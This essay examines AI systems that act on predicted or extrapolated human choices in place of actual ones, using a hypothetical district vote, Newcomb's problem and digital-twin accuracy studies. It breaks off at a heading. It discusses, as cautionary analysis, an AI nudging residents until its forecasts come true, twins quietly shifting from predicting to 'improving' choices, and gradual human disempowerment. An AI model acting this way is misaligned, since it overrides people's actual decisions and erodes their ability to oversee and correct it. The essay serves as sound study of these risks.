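# AI That Acts on Predicted or Extrapolated Human Choices Instead of Actual Ones

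## What does it mean to act on a predicted choice?

An AI system that acts on behalf of people can ask them what they choose and wait for the answer. With enough data about a person, it can instead predict the answer and act on the prediction. Or it can estimate what that person would say after learning more and thinking longer, and act on the estimate.

Versions of this already exist outside AI research. Doctors have to guess at the wishes of patients who cannot speak. In what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls predictive shopping, a seller uses data on customers to buy things for them before they ask. In *Choosing Not to Choose*, Sunstein (2014) looked at how people react to this idea and found that most preferred to choose for themselves.

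In politics, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) studies digital twins, which are models built from one person's data to answer as that person would. During the 2022 presidential election, volunteers in Brazil chose between pairs of policies taken from the programmes of the two main candidates. Language models trained on those choices then had to predict preferences among proposals the volunteers had not yet judged. Gudiño-Rosero supports such twins largely because few citizens have time to study every proposal, and a twin could do some of that work for them.

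### A district with 1,000 residents

Suppose an AI settles 100 local proposals a year for a district of 1,000 residents. A proposal passes if more residents favour it than oppose it. One proposal would turn the 40 parking spaces behind the old library into a market square. The AI could settle it in any of five ways.

1. It holds a vote. Residents read the proposal and cast their ballots, and the AI carries out the result.
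2. It predicts the vote and asks for confirmation. The AI forecasts each resident's ballot and publishes the total, say 560 for and 440 against. It does nothing until a majority of those who reply have confirmed the result.
3. It predicts, acts and allows a veto. The AI sends in the builders on the strength of the forecast, and for 30 days a majority of residents can cancel the project.
4. It predicts and acts with no veto. The builders arrive and the square stays.
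5. It acts on what residents would want after ideal reflection. The AI estimates how each resident would vote with full information, plenty of time and clear thinking. It follows that total even where it expects the residents of today to vote the other way.

Voting takes a lot of time. If 1,000 residents each vote on a hundred proposals a year, they make 100,000 decisions, and at ten minutes per decision each resident spends about 17 hours a year. Asking residents to confirm their predicted votes saves them some reading, but they still have to reply. If they can veto the predictions instead, only those who object have to respond, and if there is no veto, nobody has to do anything.

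The effect of silence also depends on whether the AI needs confirmation or can act unless vetoed. A district that ignores its messages keeps its car park under the first rule and gets a market square under the second. With two proposals a week and 30 days to object to each, about eight are open at any time, and silence doesn't show whether a resident agrees or has lost track. Some decisions are also hard to reverse, since builders can dig up new paving but can't replace a hundred-year-old tree.

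### Actual, predicted and extrapolated choice

When the district votes, the AI acts on actual choices. An actual choice is a decision a person makes at the time. The system waits for that decision and then follows it.

A predicted choice is the system's forecast of the decision a person, as they are now, would make if asked. Suppose a plumber who parks behind the library believes that the car park is always full and would therefore vote against building a square there. The ticket machine's records show that half the spaces are empty, but he has never seen them. An accurate forecast predicts that he would vote no, because it includes the effect of his mistaken belief.

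A good forecast of people's choices would also reproduce their resignation. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) discusses the economist Amartya Sen's point that people who have been deprived for a long time may come to want little. If the residents of a street asked for a bus stop for twenty years and then gave up, a good forecast of their votes may show hardly any demand for one.

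An extrapolated choice is an estimate of what a person would decide under better conditions, such as with more knowledge or more time to reflect. If the plumber would drop his objection after seeing the ticket records, his extrapolated choice is a vote for the square. The AI can correctly estimate both that he would vote no now and that he would vote yes after seeing the records. Which estimate it counts depends on how the district has set it up.

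The example of this distinction that AI researchers know best comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004). Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to ask for box A, but there is also a sense in which he wants box B, which Yudkowsky calls his "volition". The essay proposes that a powerful AI should act where the extrapolated wishes of humanity agree.

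Fred's case is easy because the better-informed Fred is close to the real one. Yudkowsky grades extrapolations by their distance from the person's actual decision, which he calls "ground zero". At a short distance, the person would readily agree with the result once someone explained it. At a medium distance, they would agree only after long education and argument. At a long distance, the present-day person would find the result incomprehensible.

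The plumber's yes is a short-distance extrapolation, and the district could test it by showing him the records and asking again. It could test a predicted choice more simply, by holding the vote. A long-distance extrapolation has no comparable test, because the person whose answer would settle the matter does not exist. Gabriel similarly notes that acting on what people would want if they were rational and informed requires someone to apply "a corrective lens or filter" to the preferences they actually show, and that observation alone cannot determine what that filter should be. In the district, someone would have to decide what counts as ideal reflection before the AI could estimate its results.

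Two of the five ways combine predicted and actual choices. The AI can predict what a person would choose and ask them to confirm before it acts, or it can act on its prediction but let them veto it.

Predicting someone's vote is also a more modest task than explaining what they value. Economists call the preferences that a person's behaviour shows "revealed preferences". Gabriel points out that many different sets of goals can explain the same behaviour, which makes it hard to infer goals from it. The AI can avoid this problem if it only needs to predict the vote. It may correctly predict that the plumber will vote no but be wrong about why. The reason starts to matter when a proposal is unlike anything the district has faced before, because the plumber's past behaviour then gives little direct guidance. Gabriel gives emergencies as an example of a rarely observed situation.

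### What is good for people, and what they can be brought to want

Predicting or extrapolating a person's choice is different from judging what is in their interests. Gabriel distinguishes an AI that does what a person would want if informed from one that does what is objectively best for that person, which includes goods such as health, security, education and relationships.

Another of the year's proposals is to close the chip van outside the station. The plumber eats there four nights a week and would vote to keep it. He would vote the same way after reading every study on salt and thinking it over for a month, because he likes chips and accepts the risk. His predicted choice and his extrapolated choice are both to keep the van, although closing it would be better for his health. If the AI counts him as a vote for closure, it is acting on his interests and against both of those choices.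 Gabriel draws on David Hume to make the general point that full information and sound reasoning are compatible with any goal, including a self-destructive one.

Extrapolation and paternalism are easy to confuse because both can override what a person says, but different facts determine whether the judgment behind each is correct. An estimate of the plumber's extrapolated choice is wrong if he would decide otherwise on reflection, while a paternalistic judgment about his interests is wrong if the chips are harmless.

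The AI could also make its forecasts come true by influencing the residents. Suppose it predicts that the plumber will vote for the square, then sends him cheerful articles about markets for a month until he does. The forecast matches the vote, but this is little evidence of how well the AI understood him. The philosopher Philip Pettit describes an extreme case of the same kind in *Capability and Freedom* (2001), in which a prisoner comes to prefer life inside the walls and so gets what he prefers. Pettit thinks it absurd to say that the prisoner has made himself free by changing his preference, since he would have stayed in prison whatever he preferred.

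This kind of influence does not require any plan to persuade. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports experiments in which the mere presence of an AI prediction affected how people reasoned about their own decisions. Some participants seem to have matched their choices to what the system had supposedly predicted, even when doing so left them worse off. The effect was still detectable after participants had repeatedly seen the predictions fail. The district's second way of working could therefore influence votes, because asking people to confirm a forecast means telling them how they are expected to vote just before they decide, even though this looks like the most cautious use of forecasts.

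### Influence, and how people could lose it without dying out

People have influence over an outcome, in the plain sense, if it would have been different had they chosen or wanted something else. A single resident seldom has much influence, because one ballot in 1,000 decides a proposal only when the others are almost evenly split. All the residents together have a great deal, at least when they vote.

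Residents may also have influence over the arrangement itself, including what goes on the list of 100 proposals, whether the AI holds votes or makes forecasts, and whether the district can dismiss it. A district could have no say over its car parks and still be in charge in this wider sense if its residents could switch the AI off each January and go back to voting.

Humanity as a whole has no government and no agreed list of aims, so *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes its control as a collective capacity to "set and reset goals" that determine humanity's future. The capacity to reset goals is harder to secure, because one generation might choose its AI systems wisely and still leave the next no way to change course.

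That possibility is why some researchers worry that people could lose influence even if nobody dies. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats permanent disempowerment as a catastrophe separate from extinction, in which people lose meaningful influence over where civilisation is going and any realistic way of getting it back, though they may stay healthy and prosperous throughout. This could happen without a machine seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well only because they could not run without human participation. As AI systems become more competitive than people in one role after another, that dependence weakens, and human influence could decline through many small decisions to delegate that each look sensible.

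Sienicki and Sienicki stress that delegation alone is not disempowerment. People who hand over decisions may keep the right to take them back, the means to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. In the district, whether delegation becomes disempowerment depends largely on whether that January switch exists and works.

### The puzzle

Now suppose that the AI acts on its predictions for a year with no veto, and that it correctly predicts how each of the 1,000 residents would vote on each of the 100 proposals. Every proposal is decided as a vote would have decided it, and the same residents get their way or lose, though nobody votes. A visitor who walked through the district at the end of the year could not tell whether it had held 100 votes or none. Did the residents run their district that year?

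One answer is that the residents kept their influence, because their preferences still determined what happened to the car park. In the same way, when doctors withhold a treatment because an unconscious patient would have refused it, the patient's preference still determines what happens, as Sen held and Pettit agrees.

Another is that the AI's model of the residents replaced their influence. The builders acted on the AI's forecast, so if it had been wrong about what the residents wanted, the district would have got what was forecast instead.

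The last is that the residents' influence was weakened, because they got their way only because whoever controlled the AI kept allowing it. They were like Pettit's subject with a kindly master, where the subject's wishes count only until the master's mood changes.

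## Does the outcome still depend on the people who are predicted?

Whether the residents ran their district depends partly on how the AI's forecasts are connected to them. In a vote, the plumber changes the total directly by marking a ballot. His connection to a forecast is less direct, as in the market square example.

1. Over many years the plumber acquires tastes, beliefs and habits, which together make up his character.
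2. His character affects what he does, and some of what he does leaves records, such as past votes, letters to the council and parking fines. The AI collects these records in March.
3. In April the AI forecasts his vote from the records and adds it to its forecasts for the other 999 residents.
4. On 1 May the builders arrive if the forecast total is in favour.
5. Also on 1 May, when the district would have voted, the plumber makes up his mind about the square. His character affects this decision too, but nobody asks him for it.

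The plumber's character causes his decision and also, through the records and the forecast, helps determine whether the builders come. The decision itself does not affect whether they come.

Suppose the plumber and many of his neighbours had decided differently on 1 May, but everything before that morning had been the same. The AI would have had the same records and made the same forecast, so the builders would have done the same thing. Now suppose these people had come to love street markets five years earlier. They would have left different records, so the AI would have made a different forecast, and they would also have decided differently on 1 May.

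In a vote, what people want affects the result through what they choose, so the difference between wanting and choosing hardly matters. It does matter when a model predicts the choice. The square would have turned out differently if the residents had wanted something else for long enough to show up in the model's data, but not if they had only chosen something else on the day. So it is partly true that the residents kept their influence and partly true that a model replaced it.

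The forecast can match the plumber's choice without either causing the other, because both result from his beliefs and desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that once someone knows a common cause, one of its effects provides no further evidence about the other. Someone who already knew all the plumber's relevant beliefs and desires would learn nothing more about the forecast by hearing what he decided.

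### Accuracy and tracking

A system can be accurate without depending on the residents, even indirectly. Suppose the residents would approve 95 of this year's 100 proposals and reject 5. System A approves all 100. System B approves 91 of the 95 that the residents would approve and rejects 4 of the 5 that they would reject. Both systems get 95 proposals right.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
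| Approves, of the 95 the residents would approve | 95 | 91 |
| Approves, of the 5 the residents would reject | 5 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Approval rate when residents would approve | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Approval rate when residents would reject | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Difference between the two rates | 0 | 0.76 |

System A approves every proposal, so it needs no records and no model of anyone. It makes five mistakes, one each time the residents would have refused. System B also makes five mistakes, but it approves far less often when the residents oppose a proposal.

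If the residents became harder to please and would reject 50 of the year's 100 proposals, A would be right half the time. B would be right about 88% of the time if its two approval rates stayed the same.

Tracking is how much the prediction would have changed if the person's choice had been different. System A does not track the residents at all, since it would approve every proposal whatever they thought. The 0.76 is a sign that B may track them, but it isn't proof, because B could get the same results by rejecting every proposal that costs more than £200,000. Suppose eight proposals cost more than that, and the residents would reject four of them and one cheaper one. A rule based on price would then approve 91 of the proposals the residents like and reject 4 of the 5 they don't, without using any information about the residents. If the residents came to like expensive projects, the rule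 would still reject those projects.

The figure of 0.76 comes from comparing different proposals, whereas tracking concerns what would have happened to the same proposal if the residents had held different opinions. To measure tracking, a researcher has to vary the people. One way would be to give B the records of a neighbouring district with different opinions and see whether B's verdicts on the same proposals change in the right direction. The price rule would fail this test, however well it had performed in the original district.

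### Three changes of mind

Suppose B does work from the residents' records and forecasts 560 votes for the square and 440 against. Which changes of mind would stop the builders?

In January, 80 of the residents who had favoured the square turn against it after a trial market keeps them awake for three weekends. They sign a petition and write to the council. The AI collects the petition and letters with its other records in March, and B forecasts 480 votes for and 520 against, so construction does not go ahead. The residents' change of mind affected the outcome because it altered the data. It would not have done so if they had kept their annoyance to themselves.

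If the same 80 people change their minds in April instead, after reading that a hundred-year-old tree would have to go, construction still goes ahead. B's forecast is based on the March records, in which these residents favour the square. Their new view will affect later forecasts once the AI has collected more data, but by then the tree will be gone. Collecting data every week would help, because the forecast could then leave out only changes of mind from the last few days. But an actual vote is the most up-to-date record of how someone would vote, so a district that kept shortening the delay would end up asking people again.

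An out-of-character choice is harder to predict, even with fresh data. Suppose the vote were closer, and 500 residents would vote for the square and 499 against. The last resident is a retired teacher who has voted for every new building in twenty years. On 1 May she would surprise everyone, including herself, by voting no, and the square would fail on a tie. B forecasts a yes from her, so construction begins. B's records describe her accurately up to that morning, but the forecast is wrong because she would have departed from her past behavior.

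Only the January change affects the outcome. B could miss the other two and still score 95% for the year, because most people don't change their minds about most things in any given month. We can therefore infer very little from a high accuracy figure about how B handles residents who do change their minds.

### Newcomb's problem

Philosophers have been arguing for decades about a case with the same causal structure. The physicist William Newcomb thought of it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it through a mutual friend, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). Nozick published it in 1969.

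A woman stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque. She can take both boxes or only box B. Some time ago, a predictor who has been right in 99% of such cases forecast her choice. Box B contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected her to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected her to take both. Nothing she does now can change what is in it. Should she take both boxes or only box B?

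Her position is like that of a resident on 1 May. Her character led the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty, and it will also lead her to take one box or two. Unlike the residents, though, she makes a choice that has some effect, since she can walk away with the extra $1,000 or leave it. (Experimenters have since told real people that an AI had predicted their choices.)

If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only box B receive $990,000 on average, while people who take both boxes receive $11,000. Evidential decision theory is the view that a person should choose the act that would be the best news, which here is taking only box B. With these prizes, taking only box B has the higher average payout as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

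Causal decision theory is the view that a person should choose the act with the best effects. The money is already in box B or it isn't. If she thinks there is a probability p that the box is full, taking only box B is worth p × $1,000,000 to her. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever the value of p, so on this view she should take both.

The standard way of stating the disagreement comes from Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*. They defined two ways of adding up what an act is worth. Write D(s) for how desirable an outcome s is, and add up over all the possible outcomes:

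V(act) = Σ P(s | act) × D(s)

U(act) = Σ P(act □→ s) × D(s)

V uses the probability of the outcome given the news that she performs the act, while U uses the probability that the outcome would happen if she performed it, which is what the boxed arrow means. Gibbard and Harper start from the idea that someone weighing a major decision should ask what would happen if they did each thing, and conclude that U is the quantity to maximise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes V as a measure of how auspicious an act is and U as a measure of how effective it is.

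The same distinction applies to system B. The 0.76 is a difference between two conditional probabilities, which are the kind used to calculate V. It measures evidential dependence. Anyone who hears that the residents would reject a proposal should expect B to reject it too. The corresponding difference for U is 0, because changing the residents' decision on the day, with the past held fixed, would not change B's verdict. So for a causal theorist, the residents' decisions have no influence on what B does, however accurate B is.

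Nozick remarked that almost everyone finds the answer to Newcomb's problem obvious, but that people "divide almost evenly" over what it is. Professional philosophers were still split in a 2020 survey, in which 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one, according to the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*.

### When the predictor runs the person's own reasoning

There may be a kind of dependence that is neither causal nor merely evidential. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) introduces it with an example of two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If someone types 6288 + 1048 into each, both will show 7336. Neither calculator affects the other, but their agreement isn't a coincidence, because both compute the same sum.

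Yudkowsky and Soares treat a person's way of deciding as a mathematical function that takes in beliefs and goals and returns an act. A predictor with an accurate model of the person computes the same function, or something very close to it, before the person does. On their view, when the person reasons her way to a conclusion, she also settles what the model concluded, much as the answer to a sum settles what two calculators show. They call this logical connection "subjunctive dependence", and it can hold between events that have no causal effect on each other.

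In functional decision theory, a person should choose as if setting the output of their decision function everywhere it runs. *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), from MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky and Soares worked, summarises the aim as "the best effects across all instances of that algorithm". In Newcomb's problem, this means taking only box B.

The theory does not treat every correlation in this way. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. A harder example is the smoking lesion, an imaginary condition that makes people love smoking and separately gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. A smoker has reason to fear that she has the lesion, but she can't get rid of it by giving up. An evidential theorist seems forced to tell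 her to give up anyway, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Some evidential theorists reply that she already has this evidence from her craving. Yudkowsky and Soares would have her smoke, since the lesion does not depend on a prediction of her decision.

They also use the causal theorist's own standards to argue that the lesion and the predictor are different. Before the predictor makes a forecast, a causal theorist would gladly sign a binding contract to take only box B, because signing would cause the predictor to fill the box. The same person would see no point in signing a contract never to smoke, since that would not affect the lesion.

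Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can you control the past?* (2021) argues for this kind of control with a thought experiment. You are a deterministic AI program, and someone puts a perfect copy of you in an identical room light-years away. Each of you has a whiteboard. If you want certain words to appear on the copy's whiteboard, you only have to write them on your own. Even for a prize of ten million dollars, you could not make the two boards differ, because any trick you thought of would also occur to the copy.

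Suppose a person and her distant copy must each either send the other a million dollars or take a thousand. A causal decision theorist takes the thousand, since the copy is too far away to affect. If she thinks there is a 1% chance that the copy will send the million, she values sending at $10,000 and taking at $11,000. Carlsmith objects that $10,000 is the wrong value for sending, because anyone who sends the money in this situation receives a million, while anyone who takes the thousand receives only that.

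Carlsmith says you can control what a copy of you did yesterday, in the sense that your decision today settles what it will always have done. You can't change the past the way you change what is in your fridge by replacing milk with juice. The philosopher John Leslie had already described a universe with two matching halves, in which a person can kill a bird in the other half by throwing a stone in their own. Leslie (1991) called this "quasi-causation" and thought it just as good as ordinary causation for getting things done.

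If Carlsmith and Leslie are right, the residents of the district could have more say over the outcome than their causal influence alone gives them. Suppose the AI forecasts the plumber's vote by running an exact copy of his reasoning on the same facts. The copy reaches the same conclusion about the square that he would, so the forecast depends on how he reasons, even though his decision comes too late to cause anything.

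### The causal theorist's reply

Causal theorists accept that people who take only box B usually end up richer. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), the philosopher David Lewis responds to the taunt "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" He argues that "the riches were reserved for the irrational", because the predictor rewards people who choose irrationally. He says he never had a choice about the million, because it was already missing from the box when he chose.

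The reply depends on how to understand "if". Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, imagines two people talking on top of a building with no safety net below. One warns the other that if she jumped, she would die. She answers that she has no death wish, so if she jumped, there would be a net. Both remarks sound true. The first speaker takes the missing net as given and considers what a jump would do, while the second takes her own good sense as given and considers what would have to be true for her to jump.

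In line with her answer, one could say that if the plumber had chosen the square, he would have been someone who likes markets, so the AI would have forecast a yes. Philosophers call this backtracking, because it revises the past to fit the supposed choice. Lewis relies only on the ordinary kind of "if", which holds the past fixed. On that reading, if the plumber had decided differently on 1 May, the builders would still have had the same instructions.

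Better prediction does not change this argument. Causal theorists hold that even if the predictor could never be wrong, someone who took only box B and found a million would still have done better by taking both. They take the same view of two people who think exactly alike, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. One person's cooperation is excellent evidence that the other has cooperated, but it does not cause the other to cooperate. On this view, a year of perfect forecasts would give the decisions of the district's residents no more causal influence than a year of poor ones.

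Causal theorists can still explain why it helps to be predictable. Before the predictor makes its forecast, a person who expects to face it should cultivate a disposition to take only box B. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that anyone who can commit to one box at that stage should do so. The residents had the same advantage in January, when a change of mind could still show up in the AI's records. The dispute is about what people can do after the data have been collected.

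Functional decision theory also has consequences that are hard to accept. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes a person who must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box is free but visibly contains a bomb. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb there because she ran a simulation of the person and it chose the right-hand box. She left a note explaining her prediction, and she is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. According to MacAskill, the functional theorist has to take the left-hand box and burn to death, because if the person's reasoning led to that choice, the simulation would have made the same choice and there would be no bomb.

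The example is so troubling because the person can see the bomb. When you don't yet know what a predictor did, it is easier to believe that your reasoning settles it. A resident who can see builders digging up the car park would get little comfort from hearing that her present reasoning controls the forecast that led to the work.

A defender can answer that someone who reliably takes the left-hand box will almost never find a bomb in it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue similarly about related cases, judging a decision method by how well the people who follow it do on average. This is a good reason to want, in advance, to be such a person, but a weaker reason to think that taking the box is sensible for someone who can already see the bomb.

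Neither side has found an argument that the other must accept. Lewis called the debate a standoff, because people who take one box can consistently reject his account of why they are rich. *Two-boxing is irrational* argues, against Lewis, that a person who has decided to take both boxes can give only one aim for doing so, which is to get more than she would have got by taking one, and that this aim is not intelligible.

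The question about the district can be answered without deciding which side is right. Both sides can agree that a decision made after the forecast sends no signal to the builders, and that an exact copy of the plumber's reasoning, given the same facts, would reach his conclusion. They disagree about whether this match gives him control over the forecast or only means that he and the AI agree.

### Which predictors the argument covers

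Even if functional theorists are right about copies, most ways of predicting people don't involve copying them. MacAskill points out that a predictor might know that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. Or she might know how the person acted in the past, or have painted the transparent box their favourite colour to tempt them. Any of these methods could beat chance without working through the person's reasoning.

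An AI could similarly forecast the plumber's vote from his age, his street and his van ownership. If most van owners on his street oppose losing parking spaces, it will predict that he votes no. He may spend a week thinking about the square and decide to support it, but the forecast won't change, because his age, street and van haven't. The comparison with the calculators doesn't apply to him, because the AI isn't reproducing his reasoning. His vote and the forecast are correlated only because his circumstances influence both, as the lesion in the story causes both smoking and cancer.

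MacAskill counts such cases against functional decision theory, because the intuition in favour of taking one box doesn't seem to depend on how the predictor works. A functional theorist could accept that one should take both boxes when the predictor goes by nationality, but MacAskill thinks the theory would then lose much of its motivation. The concession is still sensible as a claim about influence, since a forecast that stays the same however a person reasons can't depend on that person's reasoning.

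It is harder to say where copying begins. MacAskill imagines a simple physical process that fills the box, then makes it slightly more complicated at each step until it becomes a predictor. At some step the functional theorist would have to switch from taking both boxes to taking one, and he finds it very implausible that such a small change could matter so much. He also doubts there is any fact about which function a physical system computes. A foreign calculator that puts a minus sign in front of every positive answer might be computing a different function from an ordinary calculator, or it might be computing the same function in a country where the minus sign means "positive".

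Yudkowsky and Soares admit to a related gap, which they call their theory's main drawback. The theory requires a person to ask what would have happened if a fixed function had given a different output, which is like asking what would follow if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336. They have no satisfactory account of how to answer such questions. Schwarz refereed their paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it, and Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* explains why the theory has gained little acceptance among academic philosophers. The Journal of Philosophy later published a defence of the theory, Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020).

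The lack of a sharp line is a serious problem for a theory that has to recommend either one box or two, but less so for the district, where dependence can come in degrees. Carlsmith finds that his sense of control is strongest when the copy or the predictor matches him whatever he does and for whatever reason. If a person and a copy differ slightly, they might still make the same important decision but act on different whims. This would weaken the case for control without eliminating it.

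Digital twins like the ones Gudiño-Rosero studied in Brazil could fall anywhere along this range. A twin is trained to match a person's answers, which it could do by learning the person's reasons or by learning how similar people tend to answer. To find out which, the district could give the plumber and his twin the same new facts one at a time, such as the ticket machine's records, the age of the tree, and the offer of a free space for his van two streets away. If the twin's answer changed whenever his did, even for facts unlike anything in his records, that would be good evidence that it followed his reasoning on questions of this kind. A twin that kept answering no because van owners usually do would fail this test.

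A twin that passed could also catch some of the changes of mind that system B missed. If the twins of the 80 residents were given the news about the tree in April, they would turn against the square, as the residents did. But somebody would have to give them the news, because without it even a perfect copy made in March would give its March answer. An exact copy of the retired teacher, with the same breakfast and the same morning's post, might even reproduce her unexpected no, but that would take far more detail than twenty years of past votes could provide.

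Even with perfect copies, the district would differ from Newcomb's problem in where the reasoning happens. The woman in front of the boxes makes a choice, so her reasoning takes place in her own head as well as in the predictor's model. In a district without votes, the plumber may never think about the square. If he doesn't, the outcome would still depend on how he would have reasoned, but the only reasoning about the square would happen inside the AI. Whether he had chosen anything would then depend on whether a detailed simulation is itself a person who chooses.

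## How accurately can a system predict one person, and does it stay accurate once it acts?

The best kind of digital twin, a model built to predict one person's choices, would give the same answers as the person for the same reasons. Researchers have mostly tested only how often the answers match. Their results range from fairly good to barely better than guessing, and much of the difference comes from which questions they asked and how they scored the answers.

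### A thousand interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test, described in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. An AI interviewed 1,052 adults in the United States for about two hours each. It asked about their life stories, families, work and current affairs, following a script that sociologists had written for another project and adding its own follow-up questions. To build a twin, the researchers gave a language model the transcript of one person's interview, about 6,500 words on average, and told it to answer as that person would.

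The participants and their twins then answered the same 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a standard American survey of attitudes to subjects such as race, religion and public policy. The twins matched about 69% of a participant's answers, while random guesses would have matched 27%.

The study's headline figure of 85% is the twins' accuracy relative to how consistently participants repeated their own answers. When participants retook the survey two weeks later, they gave the same answers 81% of the time. The twins predicted 69% of the answers correctly, so they still got nearly a third wrong. Park and colleagues divided the 69% by the 81% to get 0.85.

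Allowing for people's inconsistency makes sense because no model can predict a mood that comes and goes, but a person's consistency isn't a strict upper limit on a twin's accuracy. Suppose a woman says yes to a question four times in five, more or less at random. Two of her answers will agree 68% of the time, while a twin that always predicts yes will be right 80% of the time. The twin could therefore score above 100% on this measure and still be wrong every time she says no.

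Much of the twins' accuracy also came from facts that many people share. Given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology, the model still scored 71% on the same scale, so the interview added 14 points. Most of that gain remained when the researchers randomly deleted four fifths of each transcript. In games played for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger, the interviews did not significantly reduce the twins' errors.

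### A good score that misses the person

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025; published in Science Advances in 2026) reports a harder test. The researchers made a twin of each person by giving the language model GPT-4.1 all of that person's earlier answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and background. They then invited the people back for 19 new studies and asked the twins the same questions. In total, 1,784 people took part in at least one study, and the studies covered 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job.

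Peng and colleagues scored each twin by how close it came:

accuracy = 1 − (average distance between the two answers ÷ length of the scale)

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one point on a scale that spans six, so it scores 1 − 1/6, or about 0.833. These scores measure how close the answers are rather than the share that are correct, so they can't be compared directly with the 69% above. For each question, the researchers also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of answers rose and fell exactly in line with each other, and 0 would mean that they had no such relationship.

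| What the model had to go on | Accuracy | Correlation with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

On a seven-point scale, random answers would be off by about 2.2 points on average. A model with no information about the person would be off by 1.6 points, and a digital twin built from 500 of the person's answers would be off by 1.5. The small difference in accuracy between using this full profile and using only 14 demographic facts could easily be due to chance.

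A twin can score well without any information about the individual because people's answers tend to cluster. If nearly everyone answers 4, 5 or 6 to a question, a twin that always answers 5 will be within a point of nearly everyone's answer. Similarly, a system that approves every proposal will score well in a district where most proposals are popular.

Correlation measures how well the twins' answers reflect differences between people. Peng and colleagues imagine two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins built from demographics might answer 3 for both, while twins built from full profiles might answer 3 and 5. Each twin is off by one point, but only the second pair puts the two people in the right order.

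Correlation is therefore a better indication of how well a twin tracks its person, since it compares different people's answers to the same question. The correlation was 0.197, about as strong as the one between height and intelligence, and it was lower on political questions. Park and colleagues had reported much higher correlations, but they calculated them across many questions for one person. A twin can score well on that measure by giving generally popular answers.

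Even a correct ranking of residents by how keen they are would not be enough for the district. An AI that decides the market square question by counting predicted votes needs to know whether each person would vote yes. Knowing that the plumber is less keen than the woman next door helps little if the AI can't tell how either of them would vote.

### How the twins differ from their people

Peng and colleagues went on to look for patterns in the twins' errors and found five.

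1. Insufficient individuation: the twins resemble each other too much. Their answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average a twin's answer was closer to that of a model with no personal data than to that of its own person.
2. Stereotyping: a twin with all 500 answers came closer still to the answer that the model gave from demographic facts alone.
3. Representation bias: the twins predict some groups better than others.
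4. Ideological biases: the twins trusted other people more than their human counterparts did, and they were more willing to pay taxes for healthcare. They were also more accepting of algorithms in hiring, and found targeted advertising less intrusive.
5. Hyper-rationality: the twins had more knowledge and reasoned better than the people. On questions with a correct answer, they tended to get it right when their people didn't.

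Hyper-rationality makes predicted and extrapolated choices harder to tell apart. A model that has seen the ticket records may not answer accurately as the plumber, who hasn't, so it may forecast a yes. That would be a fair estimate of his extrapolated choice, but the district's AI would count it as a forecast of his vote. The AI would have moved from predicting residents' choices to improving them without anyone deciding that it should, and nobody could detect the change from the total alone.

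The ideological biases cause a different problem when a proposal concerns AI itself. If the district considers letting software decide who gets an allotment, twins that rate algorithms more favorably than the residents do will tend to overstate support.

### Whose choices the twins get wrong

In the study by Peng and colleagues, twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reports that accuracy also differed between groups in the Pew Research Center's tests of synthetic surveys, where errors were especially large for Republicans and Black adults.

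In an ordinary election, a resident who left school at 15 may be less likely to vote than a doctor, but if she does vote, the count records her ballot as accurately as the doctor's. When a model casts the votes, it gets some residents' views wrong more often than others', even if each resident has one twin and each twin has one vote.

Richer data may narrow these gaps. In a 2026 revision of their study, Park and colleagues built twins from both interviews and survey answers. The accuracy gap between the best and worst predicted education levels shrank from 6.9 percentage points to 2.7, and the gap between political ideologies shrank from 7.9 to 5.2. The remaining ideology gap was no larger than the gap in how consistently people in those groups answered two weeks apart. But the gap for religious attendance grew from 2.7 points to 3.9.

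The sample also included too few people who hadn't finished high school. The researchers aimed for 10.6% of participants but got 2.3%, so they could learn little about how well the method works for the group most likely to be harmed by it.

### Newer results

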